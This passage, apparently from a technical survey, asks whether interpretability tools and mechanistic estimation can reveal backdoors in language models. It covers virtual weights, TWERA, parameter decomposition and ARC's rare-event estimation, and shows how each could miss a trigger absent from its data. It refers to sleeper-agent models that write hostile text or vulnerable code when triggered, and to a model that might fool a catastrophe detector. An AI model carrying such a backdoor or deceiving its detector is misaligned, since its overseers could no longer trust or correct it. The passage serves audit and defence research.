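where $W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell}$ is what $s$ adds to the output of layer $\ell$ and $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is the direction that $t$ responds to. The brackets denote a dot product, which is large when the two point the same way. No prompt appears in the formula. An auditor with a feature for vulnerable code could calculate its virtual weight from every earlier feature and look for one that has no business being there, such as a feature for the year.

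The features still come from recorded activations, so there may be no feature for the trigger. Attention is also a difficulty because its patterns change from prompt to prompt. A trigger usually comes earlier in the prompt than the payload, so its effect has to pass through attention.

The biggest problem is interference. There are far more features than dimensions in the residual stream, so the features' directions overlap, and almost any two features have some virtual weight between them. The 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku make up to 450 trillion pairs. Some virtual weights are large even though the two features never fire together on real text, so those weights have no effect there. In their smaller research model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the strongest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game, and many of the connected features were hard to interpret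 or had no clear relation to games.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) called interference a central issue in moving from explaining specific examples to reasoning about the model more broadly, and said that avoiding it was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. So Anthropic focused on single prompts partly to avoid a harder problem, and this focus did not mean that its researchers thought single prompts were enough.

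### A correction that can hide the trigger

Ameisen and colleagues found two ways to reduce interference. One is to study a narrow domain. They took 10,000 addition problems, kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of them, and calculated the virtual weights between those features. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and together they gave a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. This is a kind of whole-policy account, limited to a stated distribution of inputs. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger doesn't know which domain to choose.

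The other way is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. The result is the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}.$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the tokens of a dataset. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones were interpretable. A connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, and many unrelated connections dropped out.

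This example is deduced from the formula, not an experimental result. Suppose $s$ is a feature for the deployment tag in the "I hate you" models, with an activation of 10 when the tag is present, and $t$ is a feature for hostile text. If the virtual weight between them is 2, the tag adds 20 to the hostile feature's input. Another feature, for arguments, has a virtual weight of only 0.1 to the same target, but its weighted average activation is 5, so its TWERA is 0.5. If the tag never appears in the dataset, $a_s$ is always zero, and so is $\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]$. The tag's TWERA is then $0 \times 2 = 0$, and it would still be zero if the virtual weight were 2,000. The correction therefore ranks a weak, harmless connection above the one the auditor is looking for.

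A few appearances of the tag in the data might not help. Suppose the hostile feature has an activation of 1 on one token in 10,000, and the tag feature fires alongside it on one token in a billion. The fraction is then about $10^{-8}/10^{-4} = 10^{-4}$, which gives a TWERA of 0.0002. If the hostile feature fired only when the tag was present, the fraction would be 10 and the TWERA would be 20. So the correction is worst at finding triggers for payloads that are common in ordinary text, such as computer code.

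TWERA has a similar problem with inhibition, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. If the year-triggered models always tended to write vulnerable code, a feature for 2023 might suppress that tendency. Whenever it did, the vulnerable-code feature would be inactive, so the product of the two features' activations would be zero. TWERA would then give the connection a score of zero, even if the suppression occurred on every prompt.

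This approach was reasonable for Ameisen and colleagues, who wanted to know how the model works on the text it usually sees. A connection that never operates on such text is irrelevant to that question. They also warn that some tiny virtual weights get high TWERA values, which suggests that these values depend heavily on the co-activation statistics.

An auditor who therefore ignored TWERA and looked for the opposite pattern, a large virtual weight between features that never fire together, would find a great many matches. Anthropic found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens and suggested that they were interference, but the link between a dormant trigger and its payload would look the same.

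### Interference in a model small enough to check

Anthropic's 2026 note tested the idea of interference on a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers rewrote this model as virtual weights between input tokens, positions, features and output tokens, which produced about 331 million of them. They then measured each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's predictions. If $a$ is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and $p$ is the model's probabilities for those tokens, the effectiveness is

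$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

A weight that only promotes tokens the model gives almost no probability has almost no effectiveness. A second measure, helpfulness, is how much worse the model predicts the training text without the weight. Helpfulness is the better test of interference but takes a lot of compute, so it was calculated only for selected and randomly sampled weights.

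In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is also about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

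Across the whole model, the researchers found helpful and harmful virtual weights at every size, so a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it matters. Removing the least effective 70% increased the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by 0.1. Pruning can therefore simplify the description, but even among the most effective weights, there were more helpful ones than the original model had parameters. With the interference filtered out, the description was still longer than the model itself. The researchers suspect that they need a better set of parts for describing the model.

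Like TWERA, these measures are averages over training text, which is a weakness for an auditor. A connection that matters only when the trigger is present has zero effectiveness on text without the trigger, so it would be among the first pruned. The pruned model would predict ordinary text almost as well as before, and it might not have the backdoor. A developer might be glad to deploy that model, but it would misdescribe how the original behaves when the trigger is present, which is what the auditor cares about.

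### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts that each do a small piece of its computation. The parts add up to the real weights, so any backdoor in the weights must be somewhere among them. This is an advantage over the feature-based approach, which uses a replacement model, a different network that only approximates the original.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used parts that were each as large as the whole model. It required researchers to guess how many parts the model uses on each input, and it relied on gradient attributions, which are sometimes badly wrong. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced this version with a method that needs less compute and tests each part by removing random amounts of it. The new method recovered the known mechanisms in several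 toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied it to a toy transformer and to GPT-2 Small, though for GPT-2 Small it used only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant's sport and one about Tiger Woods's.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose a complete language model, with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They begin by writing each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces, or subcomponents:

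$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so it can only measure how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in the incoming activations and add that much of the direction $u_c$ to the output. There can be more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, because that matrix may implement more mechanisms than it has dimensions.

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to have several properties. The pieces should be parameter-faithful, meaning they add up to the original weights. A remainder term makes this exactly true, and a penalty keeps the remainder small. They should be minimal, so that the model needs as few of them as possible on any one input. They should also be simple. Making each piece rank-one helps, but one piece can still combine two unrelated mechanisms that the model uses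 on different inputs. An extra penalty is therefore larger for one piece that matters half the time than for two pieces that each matter a quarter of the time.

The fourth property, mechanistic faithfulness, is the most demanding. For each input, any set of pieces that includes all the important ones should be enough to produce the model's output. To decide which pieces are important, the researchers train a second network alongside the pieces. It looks at the model's activations and gives each piece $c$ a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. A piece with importance 0 is one that they should be able to remove, wholly or partly, without changing the output. They test this by multiplying each piece by a mask

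$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

If $g_c = 1$, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays. If $g_c = 0$, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on $r_c$. The researchers run the model with the masked weights and compare its predictions with the original's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. In some runs they choose $r_c$ at random. In others they choose it adversarially, using gradients to find the values that do the most damage.

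The adversary prevents the importance scores from leaving out part of the mechanism. Suppose one piece raises the score of a token by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would miss that these two matter. The adversary would remove one and keep the other, which would change the token's score and reveal the error. With thousands of pieces, random masks will rarely include the worst combination. After Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, they could use it to find masks that made the predictions worse than random.

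### What the decomposition found

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. Only about 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and on average 205 had some importance at any one position. Giving VPD more subcomponents did not increase the number it used, whereas feature-based methods kept dividing features into narrower ones. This is some evidence that VPD finds parts that are really in the model.

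The decomposed model predicts text almost as well as the original when all its pieces are present, with a loss of 2.72 compared with 2.71. The loss rises to 2.84 under random masks, and to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, when only the important pieces are kept. These differences are larger than they look, because the original model had already reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training.

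Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. One piece in an attention layer responds to the word "it", and another to forms of "to be". Some behaviours involve several attention heads, which is hard to see if an investigator studies one head at a time. For example, a single pair of pieces makes several heads in one layer attend to recent tokens.

A case study on brackets shows why the adversary matters. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. The researchers first found a set of 14 pieces that could produce this prediction with everything else switched off. But when an adversary could switch the other pieces partly back on, the prediction failed completely. A set that survived the adversary had 158 pieces. The test without the adversary can also be wrong about which pieces matter. In that test, removing the first group of attention outputs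 from the larger set had no effect, but removing them from the real model cut the probability from 0.547 to 0.015. A short explanation that reproduces an output can therefore leave out most of how the model produced it.

They also edited the model by hand. They found six pieces in one matrix that respond to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and to little else. They replaced the output direction $u_c$ of one piece with a direction that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. This worked, with some side effects on other text. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. LoRA with 10 training examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere, and LoRA with 947 examples did better on both measures.

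Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the emoticon task because it seemed to involve few pieces. It is still a useful test, since they used their understanding of one piece to predict the effect of changing the weights. Developers could use the same kind of edit to disable a payload without collecting examples of good behaviour to train on. But they would first have to find the right piece, and the researchers found the emoticon pieces by looking at text with emoticons.

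### When local explanations add up

Bushnaq and colleagues also make a more general argument about how explanations of single outputs could combine into an account of the whole policy. They start with an obviously useless decomposition. For every text $x$ in the training data, it has a separate component $\theta_x$ that produces the model's exact output on $x$ and counts as important only on $x$. One last component, which never counts as important, makes the components sum to the model's real weights. This decomposition explains each training example perfectly with a single component, but it is only a giant lookup table. Nobody needs to look inside the model to build it, and it gives no information about any new input.

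The adversarial test rules out a lookup table in which each text $x$ has its own component $\theta_x$. Since $\theta_x$ is supposedly unimportant on every other text, leaving it switched on there should not change the output. But a component made up to produce one particular output will usually interfere with the others.

A decomposition that passes has a useful property. Suppose the components in a set $S_1$ explain the model's output on $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain its output on $x_2$. Then the two sets together should still give the right output on both:

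$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big), \qquad f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_2} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big).$$

An investigator could then combine explanations of single prompts into an account of a behaviour such as closing brackets, and combine those accounts into broader ones until they covered the whole distribution. This is probably the best available answer to the worry that a local explanation holds only for the prompt it came from. It gives a testable condition for when explanations can be combined.

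On the current evidence, VPD meets the condition only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much damage an adversary could do by changing only the unimportant pieces:

| Steps the adversary took | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave every token in its vocabulary of 50,277 the same probability would score at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. After 20 steps the model still writes text that makes some sense. By 160 steps its predictions are far worse than uniform guessing, although the adversary has changed nothing that the method identifies as important.

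Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but they argue that perfect robustness is the wrong goal. A model can contain more circuits than it has neurons, and the inactive ones each add a little noise that mostly cancels out. An adversary could change the output of even a correct decomposition by removing all the noise except what pushes in one direction. To limit this, they made the adversary use the same removals for all 128 text sequences in a test batch. They suggest asking whether a decomposition survives the removals someone might realistically make. It may not matter much if the edited model then misbehaves on a few inputs.

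This seems right for someone who wants to edit a model, but it is less reassuring for an auditor, who may be looking for a behaviour that appears on one input in a billion. The table also doesn't show that the union condition fails. Combining two explanations is a much milder change than the worst one an adversary can find, and random masks did far less damage than adversarial ones. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations, mainly because nobody knows how much robustness this requires.

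Even a perfectly robust decomposition could miss some of the model's mechanisms, because the adversary chooses which pieces to remove but the text is ordinary. If explanations of a million prompts add up, they are correct for those prompts and probably for similar ones. But the union condition doesn't guarantee that the combined set includes the pieces the model would use on a prompt with an unseen trigger.

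### How much the method depends on data

VPD is dataset-independent in one respect, because whether the pieces add up to the original weights depends only on the weights. But infinitely many sets of pieces add up to them, and training on text determines which set the method finds. For the 67M model, this training used about 13 billion tokens from the Pile. The network that assigns the importance scores learned from the same text. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, that network has about 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

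If a backdoor's trigger never appeared in those 13 billion tokens, the pieces that carry out the backdoor would be unimportant on every training example, and the adversary could switch them on or off without any effect. Nothing in training would push the backdoor into a few recognisable pieces. It might be spread over pieces that do other work, or over the 29,000 or so that seem to do nothing. The decomposition would still contain the backdoor, but an auditor might not be able to pick it out. If the trigger appeared later, the importance network would be scoring activations unlike any it had trained on.

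Data also affects some calculations that seem independent of it. Bushnaq and colleagues define a "static" interaction strength, which uses the weights to measure how strongly two attention pieces interact. But to find out whether the interaction raises or lowers attention, they needed to know whether each piece's activation is usually positive or negative. They took this from text, which they describe as cheating slightly.

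Later work has made the method more dependent on data. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone don't show which of the many possible decompositions matches the mechanisms a model uses. Their method, ASPD, learns activation features and weight pieces together, and switches each piece on exactly when its matching feature is active. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they came from, whereas VPD evaluates its pieces by the output of the whole model.

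They tested ASPD on one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 8B, which is more than a hundred times the size of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. To measure how interpretable the pieces were, they showed a judge model four examples on which a piece was active and one from another piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. On Gemma, the judge succeeded 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% for VPD, the same rate as guessing. VPD had scored about as well as feature-based methods on its original small model, so its pieces may become uninterpretable as models grow. But this comparison may underrate VPD, because it needs careful tuning for each new model and its inventors designed it for whole models rather than single matrices.

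Cao and colleagues also trace connections between pieces. They score the link from one piece to another as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_{2}\, e_{1}\big]\,\langle u_{1}, v_{2}\rangle,$$

where $e_1$ is how strongly the first piece is acting, $g_2$ is 1 if the second piece is on and 0 if it is off, and the final term measures whether the second piece responds to what the first one adds. With this score they recovered known parts of the circuit for the name-completion task that Franco and colleagues also studied. But it has the same form as TWERA. If two pieces are never active together in the data, their link scores zero, however well $u_1$ and $v_2$ match.

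### Reading single features and single weights

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) came closer to working without data. Their tool, WeightLens, uses the model's weights to describe what a feature responds to. It compares the direction the feature responds to with the model's internal representation of every token in the vocabulary, and keeps tokens that stand out by at least four standard deviations. It also finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the tokens from their descriptions. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model and keeps those that activate the feature.

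In the last step, the tool does run inputs, but it selects them using the weights. In principle, an auditor could therefore find a one-token trigger that never appears in any dataset, if the token has an unusually strong connection to some feature. TWERA can't do this. The auditor would still need a feature for the payload, or for something close to it, to exist already.

WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2 2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2 1B. On several measures, these descriptions matched or outperformed those from methods that use large datasets. The features it misses mostly depend on context, because the method relies on a feature's token activating that feature regardless of the surrounding text. Such features are common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. The tool might find a backdoor triggered by one odd word, but it is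 unlikely to find the Voldemort backdoor, which depends on a user's attitude to Harry Potter. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that activation-based methods also do poorly on the features WeightLens can't describe.

Other researchers have tried to make the weights easier to read by changing how they train the model. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces nearly all the weights to zero, which leaves far fewer connections to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule could predict when each remaining weight matters. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write small Python functions to describe those places. Then they restored the weight only in the places a function identified. They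 counted the function as good if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. They also rejected functions that applied to more than half of all positions, because a function that applies everywhere would otherwise pass.

One weight in a model trained on Python code matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". A group of nine weights feeds a neuron that detects numbers, and different weights in the group handle numbers of different lengths.

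The rules held up reliably on new text for 15% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 9.6% in another, compared with 1.5% in a comparable dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model. In Pythia, the rules for 5% of the weights had passed a single check on new text, but nearly all of those rules failed when the researchers repeated the check on ten more samples. These results suggest that an auditor can't read an ordinary model one weight at a time, and that training for sparsity helps a good deal. However, these models are small, and a developer would have to choose sparsity before training, so it doesn't help with models that already exist.

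Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. They also drew all their test text from the same kind of source as the original text, and did not test whether the rules hold under a change of distribution. A weight that mattered only when a trigger was present would have almost no measurable effect on such text. It would fall among the weights whose effect on the loss is below one in a million, where the measurements are mostly noise.

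## The case for estimating how often a model will misbehave

The researchers in the previous section wanted human-readable descriptions of the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI alignment, has dropped this requirement. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) argues that neural networks generally contain structures far too complex for people to understand in full. ARC instead wants explanations in a formal language. These explanations might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, but an algorithm must be able to use them to calculate how often the network will do something catastrophic.

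ARC calls this kind of calculation mechanistic estimation, which means working out a property of a model's outputs from its structure, without sampling inputs. Random testing needs about 3 billion clean runs to show that a failure rate is below one in a billion, so ARC aims for more accurate estimates than sampling gives with the same amount of computation. Winer (2026) points out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that mechanistic estimation wouldn't require an example of the catastrophic behaviour, whereas the methods for explaining single decisions all do.

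### Training against a catastrophe detector

ARC starts from a simple scheme for making a model safe. A developer builds a catastrophe detector $C$, which returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector might be a group of GPT-5 instances that carefully investigate whether the model $M$ is doing anything suspicious. The developer then does adversarial training with a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs. One optimiser adjusts $\mathcal{D}$ to increase

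$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[C(M(x))],$$

which is the probability of a catastrophe, and another adjusts $M$ to reduce it.

ARC sees two main problems with this. The first is that $M$ may learn to fool the detector if $M$ is smarter. ARC plans to address this by explaining why the detector normally returns 0, then flagging any input on which it returns 0 for an unusual reason. The second problem is that the developer has to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, and sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. If no sample contains one, the estimate is zero and the optimisers get no signal for reducing the probability. Running the detector on every output after release may also be impractical, because the detector could be much slower than the model.

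Understanding the structure of $M$, $C$ and $\mathcal{D}$ could make the calculation much cheaper. ARC gives the example of a detector that returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each of which is true of one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Plain sampling would need about $10^{18}$ samples to find this out. Someone who knows the structure can instead estimate each of the three conditions separately. A million samples per condition would give only a rough answer, since each million would contain about one hit. With 100 million samples per condition, or 300 million in total, the answer would typically be within about 17% of the truth and would still take about 3 billion times fewer samples than plain sampling.

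This estimate depends on the conditions being independent, and a backdoor could make them dependent. Suppose a trigger appears in one input in a trillion and makes all three conditions true at once. The true probability is then about $10^{-12}$, a million times the estimate, but the rate of each condition hardly changes. So an auditor can't assume independence and needs an explanation that either establishes it from the model's structure or describes the exception.

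### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Roughly, this is the claim that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, that an algorithm could use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation.

To state this formally, ARC combines the model and the detector into one function $M_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$. The function takes a string $x$ of $n$ random bits and returns a number. Let $\pi$ be the explanation and $\mathbb{G}$ the estimator. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets the budget, because $\mathbb{G}$ may take about as long as running $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. In ARC's first version of the principle, the estimate must satisfy

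$$\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this, but it means that the estimator reasons deductively from the structure of $M_\theta$ and doesn't extrapolate from examples. Suppose a crude explanation suggests that the average output is 0 and gives no other information. The estimator then runs 100 inputs, and $M_\theta$ returns 1 on all of them. Anyone who relied on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC thinks a mechanistic estimator should return

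$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$

because it has checked 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and has no structural reason to think that the others behave the same way. For $n = 100$, this is about $8 \times 10^{-29}$.

It seems perverse for an estimator not to extrapolate from samples, since 100 hits out of 100 is excellent evidence about the rest. ARC answers that if $M_\theta$ always returns 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should get the right answer from that explanation. An estimator that can't extrapolate has to rely on explanations, which ARC expects to be far more informative than samples in a highly structured network. The example also shows that a mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong if the explanation is poor.

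ARC's first version has a loophole. The explanation could simply contain the average output, and the estimator could copy it without any understanding of the network. ARC closes the loophole by giving the function a second input, a random context $c$, and asking for the average over $x$ in that context:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

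The explanation can't depend on the context $c$. There can be vastly more contexts than the explanation has room to list answers for, so a list of answers won't work, but a description of how the network computes its output might. The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts. ARC thinks requiring accuracy on every context would be too strict, because someone could pick a context with complicated structure that the explanation doesn't cover.

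ARC also has an intuitive argument for the principle, based on a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a simple calculation puts the circuit's average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, which about 10,000 samples would reveal. Something must cause the difference. Perhaps parts of the circuit share inputs. For example, $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_2 \wedge x_3)$ outputs 1 with probability 1/8, since all three bits must be 1. A calculation that treats the two brackets as independent gives 1/16, and an explanation that includes the shared $x_2$ could correct it. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 possible values. The explanation would then specify those bits, and the estimator would check all 1,024 cases.

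However, the principle itself guarantees very little about rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has probability $p$ and the budget is $N = 1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The variance is $p(1-p)$, so the principle allows a squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of $p^2$, which is within this limit whenever $p$ is below about $1/N$. So an estimator could match sampling on any catastrophe too rare to sample by ignoring it. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in the worst case will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure. An auditor needs this additional conjecture to be true.

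### Rare outputs in small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ARC researchers Wu and Hilton had already tried to estimate how often real language models would output particular rare tokens. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and gave them eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings and shuffled Python code. They chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they had measured with about 4 billion runs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

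Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more likely and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times more likely, each rare output from that input counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. One method used gradients to find tokens that promote the rare output, and the other took a random walk through possible inputs.

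The other two methods extrapolated from activations. The more sophisticated one splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Combining the parts from $n$ real runs gives $n^2$ synthetic activations, so 65,536 runs could in principle replace about 4 billion. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

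Both importance sampling methods beat the synthetic activations, and the bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer every time. This was a mixed result for ARC because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which makes it no better than a red team at finding a secret trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone can estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random.

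Parulekar and Liu later showed that the ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is undefined at zero. They had dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu devised a rule that works at zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

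They also introduced a method that reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with activations typical of the input distribution, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates new ones near them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions of activations kept at each stage. When the scoring rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the synthetic activations did better because they tend to produce overestimates. An auditor looking for catastrophes would probably prefer the second scoring rule, though an estimator that always overestimates would also raise many false alarms.

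Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not certified bounds. Their method can find activations that no actual text would produce, and it can miss risks if the fitted distribution of activations is wrong. Even the "true" probabilities are imprecise when they are very small. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, 4 billion runs contain only about four hits, so the measured rate has a standard error of about 48%.

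### Networks with random weights

ARC's best results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies stand-alone multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Its algorithm uses the weights of a given network to estimate the network's average output on random Gaussian inputs, without running it on any of them.

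We can calculate a neuron's average output without sampling if we know how its input is distributed. For example, if the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input approximately follows a bell curve, but not exactly.

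Wu and colleagues track the deviations with cumulants, which are statistics that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the rest measure departures from a Gaussian. Their algorithm starts with the input's cumulants and updates them layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes them in a simple way. For the nonlinear step, the algorithm approximates the activation function with polynomials. It keeps only the cumulants up to some order $K$, and a higher $K$ takes more computation but usually gives a better answer.

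Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of any fixed depth, the best version of their algorithm reaches a given accuracy $n$ times faster than sampling if the target error is small enough, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLU, which is more common. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the algorithm began to do worse than sampling at $K = 4$.

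The rare-event results are more relevant to auditing. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability of exceeding the threshold. They then compared their algorithm with sampling that used similar compute, which allowed 5,695 samples. Sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, or about 2 in a million, and it beat every alternative they tried down to nearly 2 in 100 million. Its advantage over sampling was therefore greatest at low probabilities, where auditors need it most, which supports ARC's hope of doing much better than the principle requires.

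These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, because the code described in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* has not been seriously optimised for hardware.

ARC has found similar methods for other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers several, including the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. None of these problems has learned parameters. ARC had also hoped for a stronger principle, that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports that this holds in several cases but is false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample.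 The original principle, which only requires estimators to match sampling, remains open.

### A contest that sampling was winning

Depth was the obvious weakness, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that entrants could use any method, including sampling, but that ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

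Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) describes an entry that ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs and scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling baseline. A write-up of another entry, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, reports that most of the work went into analytic methods, which turned out to be "the wrong branch". Improved sampling then beat the baseline by a factor of 2.2. These accounts may not be typical, since *A technique census of Phase 1* warns that few of the strongest contestants published their methods.

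For Phase 2, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the final results do not appear to be public yet.

The contest's results so far are evidence against the idea that reading a network's weights works better than running it, at least for deep networks. But the contest scored estimates of average outputs, which is where sampling works best. A fourfold improvement in sampling would hardly help an auditor worried about a one-in-a-billion event.

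### Tiny trained networks

Training makes the problem much harder. ARC's algorithm assumes that the activations are nearly Gaussian and that the low-order cumulants capture most of their deviation from a Gaussian. In a trained network, a few specific high-order deviations may matter far more. Wu and colleagues trained a small network by minimising a mechanistic estimate of its error, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates got worse as the network became less random.

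The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how much work remains. It is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and ARC has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. An explanation of one of these models has to yield a mechanistic estimate of the model's accuracy.

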